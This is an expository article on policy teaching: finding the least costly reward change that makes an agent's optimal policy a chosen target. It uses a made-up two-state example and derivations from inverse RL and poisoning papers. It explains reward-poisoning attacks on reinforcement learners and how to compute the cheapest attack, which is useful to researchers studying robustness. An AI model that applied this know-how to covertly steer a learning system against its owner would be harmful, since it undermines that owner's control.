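# Changing rewards at least cost so that an agent adopts a chosen policy

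## The problem: choosing rewards when one cannot choose actions

Policy teaching is the problem of getting an agent to adopt a particular behaviour by changing its rewards, when nobody can dictate its actions. The agent may be a person, a company or a learning program. It repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, receives a reward after each step, and settles on the behaviour that earns it the most. A designer prefers a different behaviour and can change the rewards at a cost. The designer therefore looks for the smallest or least costly change that leads the agent, still acting in its own interest, to adopt that behaviour.

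Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, give everyday examples: a teacher who hands out gold stars for correct homework, parents who allow more television to a child who comes home after school, and a firm that discounts its products. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, add a navigation app whose operator wants users to try little-used roads. The designer can also be hostile. In reward poisoning, someone tampers with the rewards that a learning system sees and may steer it to a policy its owner never wanted. The literature calls this designer an attacker. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, point out that the mathematics is the same whether the designer is a teacher or an attacker.

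### The agent's side

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). A policy π assigns an action to each state.

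The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following the policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in s once and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum over s′, and V(s) = Q(s, π(s)).

A policy is optimal if, in every state, its own action has the highest Q-value.

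Sometimes it is handier to have one number for a whole policy. The occupancy μ(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and the shares add up to 1. The score ρ is the policy's expected return from the start, scaled by 1 − γ so that it reads like an average reward per step. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, compute it as

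ρ(π, R) = Σ μ(s) R(s, π(s)), with the sum over states.

A designer who touches only the rewards leaves every occupancy as it was, so each policy's score moves linearly with the rewards. Much of the tractability of the problem comes from that. (Not everyone discounts. Ben-Porat and colleagues count a fixed number of steps, and Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, treat discounted and long-run average reward with one set of formulas.)

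### A two-state example

An agent starts in state A of a world with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A, while "go" gives 0 and leads to B. In B, "stay" gives 0.5 and keeps the agent in B, while "back" gives 0 and leads to A. This example is made up, and its numbers, here and later, come from arithmetic, not experiments. Ma, Sun and colleagues tested their attack on a similar world in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), but there staying gives a reward of 1 in both states.

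Staying in A forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From B, returning to A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying in B is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. So if the rewards are unchanged, the agent stays in A and returns there from B. The designer wants it to follow the target policy π†, which is to go to B and stay there. Starting from A, this policy is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

| State | Action | Reward | Q-value if the agent then acts optimally | Q-value if the agent then follows π† |
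|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| A | go | 0 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| B | stay | 0.5 | 8.6 | 5 |
| B | back | 0 | 9 | 4.05 |

Only the last column matters to the designer. An agent already committed to the target policy has no reason to leave B, since staying gives 5 and going back gives 4.05. In A, however, it would do better to stay one more step, which gives 5.05, than to go, which gives 4.5. The designer therefore has only one gap to close, of 0.55, even though the target disagrees with the agent's preferred action in both states.

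No bonus for going to B, whatever its size, makes going there and staying the agent's best choice. If the bonus is below 1.9, the agent stays in A. If it is above 1.9, the agent goes to B but then returns to A so that it can collect the bonus again, because going back and forth with a bonus of x is worth x/0.19. The designer therefore has to consider how rewarding the wanted action affects the agent's choices elsewhere.

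### Two optimisations, one inside the other

Write R for the original rewards and R′ for the changed ones. The designer's problem is then

minimise cost(R, R′) over R′, subject to: π† is the policy that maximises ρ(π, R′).

This is a bilevel problem because its constraint is itself an optimisation problem, the one the agent solves. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

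Bilevel problems are difficult because a small change in the rewards can abruptly change the agent's response. The example agent stays in A for good if the reward for staying is 0.46, but leaves for good if it is 0.44. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that two bonus schemes can be arbitrarily close and still give the leader very different results, which makes the usual techniques fail. They study a leader who has her own rewards and wants the best policy she can induce within her budget. Fixing the target policy in advance removes most of the difficulty, because the designer then only has to write down the conditions that make that policy optimal for the agent. When the agent's own rewards are known, *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) reduces this case to a linear program.

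If the reward for staying in A is exactly 0.45, staying forever and following the target policy are both worth 4.5, so the agent could do either. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that it picks the one the designer prefers. Ma and colleagues require the target to be the only optimal policy. But then a designer who changes just this one reward has no smallest sufficient change, because every value below 0.45 works and none of them is the highest. Requiring the target to beat its alternatives by a margin ε solves this. Ma and colleagues measure the margin in Q-values, requiring Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state and every other action. Rakhsha and colleagues measure it in scores, requiring ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy. The two margins are not interchangeable. In the example, the action "back" trails by 0.95 in Q-values, but the policy of going to B and coming back trails the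 target by only 0.45 in score, because it spends less than half of its discounted time in B.

All this relies on several assumptions about the agent. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) assume that the agent can compute its optimal policy, that the designer can observe that policy, that the agent adds any incentive to its own fixed reward and plans on the total, and that it does not act strategically now to get better incentives later. They concede that several of these assumptions are hard to satisfy, but argue that mild violations do little damage. The poisoning papers usually assume that the attacker fully knows the original rewards and transitions, though in the attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues the attacker does not know the agent's algorithm.

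### What counts as cost

Papers on this problem define cost differently, and the choice of definition can reverse which of two reward changes costs less. In the example, either of two changes makes the agent adopt the target policy. The designer can cut the reward for staying in A from 1 to 0.4, which makes staying there forever worth 4, less than the target policy's 4.5. Or the designer can raise the reward for staying in B from 0.5 to 1.2, which makes the target policy worth 10.8, more than the 10 from staying in A.

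One measure is the norm of the change, which is the size of R′ − R as a list of numbers, regardless of what the agent then does. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest. Here only one entry changes, so all three give 0.6 for the cut and 0.7 for the raise, but they can differ when several entries change. Banihashem and colleagues use ℓ2. Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose the norm and apply it to the reward entries of a stored data set. Rakhsha and colleagues consider ℓ∞ the most suitable when the agent receives the whole altered MDP and plans in it. For an attacker, the norm is a loose proxy for the risk of detection, which depends on what the system's owner actually checks.

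A designer who pays incentives in real money cares about the payments actually made. Zhang and Parkes measure the expected discounted sum of incentives that the agent collects from the start while it follows the target policy. They allow no punishments, which rules out the cut in A. The raise in B pays 0.7 at every step from the second onwards, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.7/0.1 = 6.3. A promised incentive that the agent never collects costs nothing. Ben-Porat and colleagues also have a principal who pays, but their budget limits the sum of the bonuses over all state-action pairs, however often the agent collects each one. By this measure the raise costs 0.7, as it does under a norm.

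The third measure applies to agents that learn as they go. The designer can alter each reward before the agent sees it, and the cost is the total alteration over time. Rakhsha and colleagues use the average per step. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds up the absolute changes over all the learner's episodes, and counts an environment as attackable only if that total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. On this measure the cut in A costs far less than the raise, because the designer has to alter a reward only when the learner stays in A, and a learner that has settled on the target rarely does. Over 1,000 steps in B, the raise costs 700 and the cut costs nothing.

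### Origins

The oldest related problem is inverse optimisation. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) defines it as finding the smallest change to an optimisation problem's cost vector that makes a given feasible solution optimal. Geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems, and Ahuja and Orlin credit Burton and Toint's 1992 study of inverse shortest paths, for use in seismic tomography, with bringing the interest into mathematical programming. Road tolls are the application closest to policy teaching. Each driver picks the route with the lowest cost to him, a planner wants the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel cost, and tolls can lead drivers to produce that pattern. Minimising the total toll corresponds to the ℓ1 norm, and minimising the largest single toll corresponds to ℓ∞.

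Game theorists have studied a similar question in terms of incentives. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which dates from 2003, considers an interested party who cannot change the rules of a game, forbid strategies or collect fines, and can only promise non-negative payments. The k is the amount the party ends up having to pay.

In 2008, Zhang and Parkes extended the question to sequential decisions, in one paper on inducing a given policy and another on finding the best policy that limited incentives can induce. They considered their problem different from those in the large economic literature on principals and agents, which mostly deals with actions that the principal cannot see, in simpler settings and with known preferences. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, later gave a framework that covers limited changes to any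 part of an agent's surroundings.

The security version came about a decade later. Researchers had already poisoned the training data of supervised learners and of multi-armed bandits, which are choice problems with a single state. In 2019 Ma and colleagues extended this to learners that plan over many states, by editing the rewards in a stored data set. In 2020 Rakhsha and colleagues added attacks on the transitions and on agents that are still learning. Early researchers mostly studied how to attack, while Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study which environments cannot be attacked with small changes.

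### How this differs from reward shaping

Reward shaping also adds rewards to influence a learning agent, but it usually has a different aim. According to Ma and colleagues, shaping keeps the optimal policy and tries to reach it faster, while policy poisoning installs a different policy and tries to keep the change in rewards small. The name can cause confusion, especially since Ben-Porat and colleagues use "reward shaping" for the problem they study.

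Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), added to the reward for moving from s to s′, keeps every optimal policy optimal. Here Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Any other change, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP.

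In the example, let Φ be 0 in A and 10 in B. The reward is now 9 for going to B, −0.5 for staying in B and −10 for going back. The agent still stays in A, because the deductions in B cancel the 9: going is worth 8.1, as before, and staying is worth 10. If the same 9 were added without the deductions, the agent would go back and forth between the states. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to additions that do not come from a potential. The designer in policy teaching needs an addition of that kind, one that changes the optimal policy, and has to make sure that the new optimum is the target policy.

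## Which rewards make a given policy optimal

For a fixed target policy, the Q-values are linear in the rewards. The designer can therefore replace the agent's optimisation with linear inequalities that require the target policy's action to have the highest Q-value in every state. Any rewards that satisfy these inequalities make the target policy optimal.

### Ng and Russell's condition

The inequalities come from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and works back to rewards that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced them in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R list the rewards, one per state. A policy π is optimal if and only if

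(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where every entry of the result has to be at least zero.

Row s of the matrix Pπ lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes the policy's action in state s. Pa is the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γPπ)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π. Multiplying this inverse by the rewards gives V, the value of the policy in each state. For each state, (Pπ − Pa)V is the average value of the next state after the policy's action minus its average value after action a.

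So the policy is optimal if its action always leads, on average, to a next state at least as good as any other action would. The reward in the current state drops out because the agent receives it whatever it does, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman optimality condition. When the reward also depends on the action, it no longer cancels, and the condition becomes

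R(s, π(s)) − R(s, a) + γ · Σ [P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a,

with the sum over s′ and V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹Rπ, where Rπ lists the rewards R(s, π(s)). The left side is the Q-value of the policy's action minus the Q-value of a, which from here on is the gap of a in s.

Whether a designer can make a policy strictly optimal depends on whether rewards attach to states or to state-action pairs. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a world with two states and the actions "stay" and "move". If rewards attach only to states, staying in both states is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and then moving is just as good, so no state reward makes staying strictly best. With rewards on state-action pairs, the designer can always make the chosen policy strictly best, for instance by giving the same positive reward c to every pair that matches the policy and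 zero to the rest. The agent then loses exactly c each time it departs from the policy.

These conditions are linear only if the designer keeps the transitions fixed. If the designer can change them too, the visit counts become unknowns that multiply the rewards, and Rakhsha and colleagues find that the resulting problem is non-convex and hard to solve in general.

Ng and Russell considered it a difficulty that so many rewards satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for every policy, since the agent is then indifferent to everything. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the collection of rewards that explain one policy the feasible set. Someone who wants to know an agent's true reward needs an extra rule for choosing from this set, and Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward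 that most clearly separates the observed policy from the others. The choice is easier for a designer, who can look for the member of the set nearest the agent's original reward. But the designer also has to get the scale right. Zhang and Parkes mention a five-dollar discount on a car, which may be the right kind of incentive but is far too small.

### The two inequalities in the example

In the two-state example the target policy is to go from A to B and stay there. An agent that starts in A and follows it visits A once and B 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times, counting visits at their discounted worth. One that starts in B visits B 10 times. Write d(A, go) for the change to the reward for going, and likewise for the other three rewards. The values under the changed rewards are then

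V(A) = d(A, go) + 9 · (0.5 + d(B, stay)) and V(B) = 10 · (0.5 + d(B, stay)).

In A, the agent can go now, which is worth V(A), or stay one more step and then go, which is worth 1 + d(A, stay) + 0.9 · V(A). In B, it can stay, which is worth V(B), or go back and then return, which is worth d(B, back) + 0.9 · V(A). With a margin of 0.1 in Q-values, the designer needs

- in A: 0.1 · d(A, go) + 0.9 · d(B, stay) − d(A, stay) ≥ 0.65
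- in B: 1.9 · d(B, stay) − 0.9 · d(A, go) − d(B, back) ≥ −0.85

The unchanged rewards satisfy the inequality for B with 0.85 to spare, so only the inequality for A binds. Its right side is the original shortfall of 0.55 plus the margin. The designer earlier considered cutting the reward for staying in A to 0.4 or raising the reward for staying in B to 1.2. Either change makes the target optimal, but the gaps are only 0.05 and 0.08, respectively. To reach the margin, he has to cut the reward for staying in A to 0.35 or raise the reward for staying in B to about 1.22.

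The coefficients also show why a bonus for going fails. In A, only a tenth of the bonus counts in favour of going, because an agent that stays one more step still collects it one step later. The inequality for A therefore requires a bonus of at least 6.5. But in B, 0.9 of the bonus counts in favour of going back, so the inequality for B fails once the bonus exceeds about 0.94.

### Why it is enough to check the neighbours

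There are |A|^|S| policies that assign one action to each state, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. An optimal target must score at least as well as each of the others. With 20 states and 5 actions, a size that Zhang and Parkes reached in their experiments, that makes about 95 trillion comparisons. The same problem has |S||A| − |S| = 80 Q-value inequalities, each comparing the target with a neighbour policy that takes a different action in exactly one state.

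Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the neighbours suffice even when the designer wants a margin: a policy beats every other policy by ε in score if and only if it beats every neighbour by ε. They proved this first for agents that maximise their long-run average reward and later for discounting agents as well. The proof rests on an identity from earlier work that relates the scores of any two policies π and π′:

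ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ μ′(s) · [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))], with the sum over states.

Here μ′ is the occupancy of π′, and the Q-values are those of π. The identity follows from comparing two choices at each step of an agent that follows π′. Switching to π at once has value V(s), while taking one more action from π′ before switching has value equal to the current reward plus γ times V of the next state. When we subtract the second value from the first, discount these differences and add them up over time, every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the value of π from the start minus the discounted rewards that π′ collects. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns both into scores.

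If no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the target's action there, every bracket is zero or more when π is the target, so no other policy can score higher. Proving that the target scores higher than every other policy by a margin takes more argument, because a policy that departs from the target in several states might spend little time in each of them and so score only slightly lower.

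Rakhsha and colleagues deal with this by replacing a policy's actions with the target's, one state at a time. The target beats all its neighbours, so all its gaps are positive and it is the only optimal policy. A policy that differs from it in k > 1 states therefore scores strictly less. Applying the identity with the two policies' roles swapped, using the other policy's Q-values and the target's occupancy, gives a positive total. At least one term is therefore positive, and switching to the target's action in that state is an improvement. The resulting policy differs from the target in k − 1 states and scores no lower than before. Repeating this eventually produces a neighbour, which scores at least ε below the target. No switch lowered the score, so the original policy also scores at least ε below the target.

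The proof assumes that the agent visits every state under every policy. This is false in the example, where an agent that stays in A never visits B. But it is enough for the agent to visit every state under the target policy. Any policy that differs from the target then has some chance of reaching a state where it differs, so the same argument works.

### Converting a score margin into a Q-value margin

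For a neighbour that takes action a in state s, only one term of the identity is left:

score gap = μ′(s) · Q-value gap,

where μ′(s) is the neighbour policy's occupancy of s. A score margin of ε is therefore the same as a Q-value margin of ε/μ′(s) for that action. Since reward changes leave the occupancies alone, the designer can work them out in advance and the inequalities remain linear.

He does not have to simulate every neighbour either. Rakhsha and colleagues derive the occupancy from the time that the target policy takes to reach s:

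μ′(s) = (1 − (1 − γ)T₀) / (1 + γTₐ).

T₀ is the expected discounted number of steps to s from the start, and Tₐ is the same quantity from wherever action a leads. A trip of L steps counts as 1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1), or zero if the agent is already in s. In the example, both trips take one step for the action of going back from B, which gives 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

| Neighbour policy | Occupancy of the state where it departs | Q-value gap | Score gap | Q-value gap needed for a score margin of 0.1 |
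|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0.1 |
| Go to B, then back | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

No occupancy exceeds 1, so a score margin of ε guarantees a Q-value margin of at least ε, but the converse does not hold. If the neighbour policy spends a hundredth of its discounted time in the state where it departs from the chosen policy, a score margin of 0.1 requires a Q-value gap of 10 there. A designer who measures the margin in scores may therefore have to change rewards the most in states that have little effect on the agent's return.

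Even Q-value margins differ slightly between papers. In one of their 2008 papers, Zhang and Parkes require the left side of Ng and Russell's condition to be at least ε. That expression omits a factor of γ, so an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a Q-value gap of 0.09 when γ is 0.9. In their other 2008 paper, they apply ε directly to the Q-value gap.

### Ties and imperfect agents

Any positive margin rules out ties for an agent that optimises perfectly, but the size of the margin matters when the agent makes mistakes.

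Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent estimates Q-values from experience and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If all its estimates are within ε/2 of the true optimal Q-values, the agent may overrate one action by ε/2 and underrate another by ε/2, so the action it prefers can be worse than the best by at most ε. Rakhsha and colleagues use this argument to show that such an agent ends up with a policy whose score is within ε of the optimum. If the target action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by more than ε in every state, the agent prefers the target action in every state. In the example, a margin of 0.1 is enough as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.05. The agent will still take some random actions to explore.

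The size of a margin matters only relative to the agent's estimation errors. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies all the gaps by ten without changing the agent's preferences, and if its errors grow in proportion, the agent is as likely to go wrong as before.

### States that the target never visits

Suppose the agent in the example starts in B instead of A. If it follows the target, it stays in B and never reaches A. The neighbour policy that would stay in A has the same score as the target, because the two differ only in A, which neither reaches. No reward can therefore give the target a positive score margin over that neighbour. Rakhsha and colleagues rule out this case by assumption.

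The designer still cannot ignore A, since with the original rewards the agent leaves B for A and stays there. The gap in B does not show this, because the Q-value of going to A assumes that the agent returns to B at the next step. An action can be unattractive if the agent follows the target policy afterwards but attractive if it does not.

Requiring a Q-value margin in every state, visited or not, closes the loophole, because the target's action is then best in A as well. But it can require a larger reward change than necessary. Even without a margin, making the target optimal in both states by lowering the reward for staying in A takes a cut of 0.55, to 0.45. Keeping the agent in B takes a cut of only about 0.44, to 0.556, because going back to A and staying there is then worth no more than the 5 that staying in B yields. At a reward of 0.5, for example, an agent placed in A would stay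 there, but an agent that starts in B would stay in B.

A designer who cares only about what the agent actually does can also use linear inequalities. The value of each unvisited state becomes an unknown that must be at least as high as what any action there would yield. In each visited state, the value must equal what the target's action yields and exceed every alternative by the margin. In the example, staying in B fixes V(B) at 5. V(A) must be at least ten times the reward for staying in A, and 0.9 · V(A) can be at most 5, so that reward is again limited to 0.556. The designer can leave the action in A unspecified because the agent never uses its plan for A. The problem is much harder if the designer would accept any of several policies that behave differently in visited states.

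### Reward changes that affect no comparison

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, lists it among the reasons why behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's reward. Shaping also leaves every margin unchanged, which is useful to a designer who needs one.

To check this, suppose that shaping with a potential Φ changes a policy's value in each state from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). The new Q-value of an action a in s is then the old reward, plus the added term γΣP(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), plus γΣP(s′ | s, a)(V(s′) − Φ(s′)). The terms with Φ(s′) cancel, leaving Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q is the Q-value before shaping. This confirms the supposition. All the Q-values in a state fall by Φ(s), so the gaps between them stay the same. Every policy's score falls by 1 − γ times the average of Φ over the starting states,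 so the score margins also stay the same.

A potential assigns one number to each state, and different potentials always give different reward changes when γ is below 1. The designer can therefore move any suitable reward any distance, forwards or backwards, in |S| independent directions and keep it suitable. No other independent direction has this property. The rewards consist of |S||A| numbers, and there are |S||A| − |S| gaps, each of which the designer can set freely by changing the reward of the corresponding action. The potentials account for the remaining |S| numbers.

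This helps to find small changes. Suppose that a designer has found a change d that works, and that part of it lies along a shaping direction. Removing that part affects no gap, so the remainder still works, and by Pythagoras's theorem it has a smaller ℓ2 norm. The smallest ℓ2 change is therefore orthogonal to every shaping direction. Written out, this means that for each state the changes to the actions available there add up to γ times the changes to the actions that lead there, each weighted by its probability of leading there. In the example,

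- for A: d(A, stay) + d(A, go) = 0.9 · (d(A, stay) + d(B, back))
- for B: d(B, stay) + d(B, back) = 0.9 · (d(A, go) + d(B, stay))

Cutting the reward for staying in A by 0.65 and changing nothing else breaks the rule for A, since −0.65 is not 0.9 times −0.65. The designer can do better by also raising all four rewards by 0.1625. An equal raise everywhere is a shaping reward with a constant potential, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices, but it reduces the ℓ2 norm of the whole change from 0.65 to about 0.56. The raise makes sense only if the designer wants to keep that norm small. If he pays the agent in money, it costs him 0.1625 at every step.

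## The cheapest reward change and bounds on its cost

To find the suitable rewards closest to the original ones, Rakhsha and colleagues take the neighbour inequalities as constraints and solve

minimise ‖R′ − R‖p over R′, subject to: ρ(π†, R′) ≥ ρ(π†{s;a}, R′) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

Here π†{s;a} is the neighbour policy that takes action a in state s. For p ≥ 1, the norm ‖x‖p is the p-th root of Σ|x|^p. This includes ℓ1 and ℓ2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.

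Every constraint is linear in R′ and the norm is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Under ℓ1, the problem becomes a linear program if the designer adds a helper variable t(s, a) for each reward, requires the change in that reward to lie between −t(s, a) and t(s, a), and minimises the sum of the helpers. Under ℓ∞, a single helper shared by all the rewards is enough. Under ℓ2, the problem is a quadratic program. Standard solvers handle all three in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

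Ma and colleagues formulate a similar program with the margin in Q-values, which are extra unknowns related to the rewards by linear equations. Ordinary planning equations contain a maximum over actions, which is not linear. Here the constraints force the target policy's action to be the best one, so its Q-value can replace the maximum.

If the designer may change rewards by any amount, a solution always exists. The designer can lower the reward of every action the target policy does not take until each neighbouring policy scores far enough below the target. The target never collects those rewards, so its score does not change. If each reward's change is capped, a solution exists exactly when the smallest sufficient ℓ∞ change is within the cap.

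### The example under three norms

With a margin of 0.1 in Q-values, the inequality for A in the two-state example is

0.1 · d(A, go) + 0.9 · d(B, stay) − d(A, stay) ≥ 0.65.

When only one inequality binds, the cheapest change can be written down directly. Let w be the vector of coefficients in that inequality. By Hölder's inequality, a change d raises the left side by at most ‖w‖q · ‖d‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some change achieves this bound. The left side must rise by 0.65, so the minimum cost is 0.65/‖w‖q. For ℓ1 cost, ‖w‖q is the largest absolute entry of w, 1. For ℓ2 it is √1.82 ≈ 1.349, and for ℓ∞ it is the sum of the absolute entries, 2.

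| Norm minimised | Cost | Change to "stay" in A | Change to "go" in A | Change to "stay" in B | Gap in A | Gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.65 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| ℓ2 | 0.482 | −0.357 | +0.036 | +0.321 | 0.1 | 1.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.325 | −0.325 | +0.325 | +0.325 | 0.1 | 1.28 |

The reward for going back from B stays at 0 in all three rows, although under ℓ∞ it could change by up to 0.325 in either direction without raising the cost.

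We can check the ℓ2 row using its new rewards, which are 0.643 for staying in A, 0.036 for going to B and 0.821 for staying in B. Staying in B forever is worth 8.21, and going there from A is worth 0.036 + 0.9 · 8.21 = 7.43. Staying in A for one more step is worth 0.643 + 0.9 · 7.43 = 7.33, which is 0.1 less. Going back from B is worth 0.9 · 7.43 = 6.69, well below 8.21, so the inequality for B holds and we were justified in ignoring it. The three solutions also meet a margin of 0.1 in scores, because the agent that stays in A spends all its time there and the gap in B exceeds the required 0.21.

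The ℓ2 change is orthogonal to every shaping direction, as the smallest change must be. The changes to A's actions add up to −0.357 + 0.036 = −0.321, which is 0.9 times the −0.357 change to the only altered action that leads back to A. The changes to B's actions add up to 0.321, which is 0.9 times (0.036 + 0.321), the total change to the actions that lead to B.

The three norms lead to quite different interventions. Under ℓ1 the designer changes only the most influential reward, while under ℓ∞ he changes every useful reward by the same amount. The ℓ∞ solution changes rewards by 0.975 in total, 50% more than the single cut in the ℓ1 solution. If the designer pays the agent the new rewards, an agent that follows the target collects an extra 3.25 over its lifetime under the ℓ∞ solution and 2.93 under the ℓ2 solution, but nothing extra under the ℓ1 solution.

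The cost increases with the margin at a constant rate as long as the same inequality binds. Each additional 0.1 of margin adds 0.1 to the ℓ1 cost, 0.074 to the ℓ2 cost and 0.05 to the ℓ∞ cost. With no margin, the costs are 0.55, 0.408 and 0.275.

### The target's shortfall

In larger problems several inequalities bind at once and the cost has no simple formula. Rakhsha and colleagues bound it with a quantity that the designer can compute from the original rewards. For each off-target action a in state s, the shortfall is

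χ(s, a) = max{0, [ρ(π†{s;a}) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ′(s)},

where μ′(s) is the neighbour policy's occupancy of s. For the target's own actions χ is zero. The division converts scores into Q-values, so χ(s, a) is the amount by which the Q-value of a must fall, relative to that of the target's action, for the target to have its margin. If the target already beats a neighbour by enough, the shortfall against that neighbour is zero.

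In the example, the target policy scores 0.55 less than the neighbour that stays in A, so with the margin of 0.1, χ(A, stay) = 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65. The target scores higher than the neighbour that goes to B and comes back, and the difference is more than the margin, so χ(B, back) = 0.

For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the cost of the cheapest change then satisfies

(α/2) · ‖χ‖∞ ≤ ‖R′ − R‖p ≤ ‖χ‖p.

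α measures how little the next state depends on the current state and action. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of leading to that state. It is 1 if the pairs have identical next-state probabilities and 0 if they never lead to the same state. α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs. When α is 1, the next state has the same distribution whatever the agent does, and when α is near 0, an action can have lasting consequences.

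### Where the upper bound comes from

The upper bound, ‖χ‖p, is the cost of lowering the reward of each off-target action by its shortfall χ(s, a). A neighbour policy takes only one off-target action, so this change lowers its score by μ′(s) · χ(s, a). The target's score stays the same, so the reduction is just enough to put the neighbour ε below it. It is enough to check the neighbours, so every other policy also scores at least ε below the target.

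The same change has the lowest cost when the designer must leave the target policy's rewards unchanged. Each constraint then involves only one reward the designer can alter, and that reward must fall by at least χ(s, a). This restricted version suits attacks on agents that are still learning.

If he may also change the target's rewards, he can halve the upper bound for ℓ∞. Suppose he lowers every off-target reward by ‖χ‖∞, the largest shortfall, and then raises all rewards by half that amount. Raising all rewards equally doesn't change how policies compare. The off-target rewards end up ½‖χ‖∞ lower than they began and the target's rewards ½‖χ‖∞ higher, so no reward changes by more than half the largest shortfall. In the example, the halved bound is 0.325, which equals the optimum.

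### Where the lower bound comes from

The lower bound has to hold for every successful change, including those that use the target's own rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues adapt a proof by Ma and colleagues. The proof uses the span of a list of numbers, which is the largest entry minus the smallest.

Let ΔQ be the change in the target policy's Q-values caused by the reward change, and let (s, a) be the state-action pair with the largest shortfall. The reward change must raise the Q-value of the target's action in s relative to that of a by at least χ(s, a) = ‖χ‖∞. Two entries of ΔQ therefore differ by at least ‖χ‖∞, so its span is at least that large.

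The next step limits how large a span the reward change can produce. By the definition of Q-values,

ΔQ(s, a) = ΔR(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) ΔV(s′), with the sum over s′.

If no reward moves by more than c, the span of ΔR is at most 2c. The second term averages ΔV over next states, and averaging narrows the span. Any two state-action pairs share at least a fraction α of their next-state probability, and on that shared part the two averages agree. Only the remaining 1 − α can make them differ. The span of the averages is therefore at most 1 − α times the span of ΔV, which is itself no larger than the span of ΔQ, because each ΔV(s′) is also the entry of ΔQ for the target's action in s′. Putting the terms together,

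span(ΔQ) ≤ 2c + γ(1 − α) · span(ΔQ).

Solving for c gives c ≥ ½ · (1 − γ + γα) · span(ΔQ), and the span is at least ‖χ‖∞. With long-run average rewards, γ is effectively 1, so the factor multiplying the span becomes α/2. Rewards are then measured relative to the policy's average, which shifts all Q-values equally and so does not affect the span. The bound also holds for the other ℓp norms because the ℓ∞ norm of a change never exceeds its ℓp norm.

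### The discounted bound

For discounting agents the same argument gives

½ · (1 − γ + γα) · ‖χ‖∞ ≤ ‖R′ − R‖p ≤ ‖χ‖p.

In their longer paper, Rakhsha and colleagues state a more general theorem for an attacker who can change transitions as well as rewards. Its lower bound omits the margin from the shortfall and uses a somewhat smaller α, because the attacker might alter the transitions that both depend on. They note that the bound for rewards alone can be slightly tighter. When transitions are fixed, the bound can include the margin and the full α, and the proof gives the form above.

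In the example, α is 0 because staying in A and going to B never lead to the same state. The lower bound would therefore be zero under average rewards. With discounting it is 0.05 · 0.65 = 0.0325, which is positive but only a tenth of the true ℓ∞ cost.

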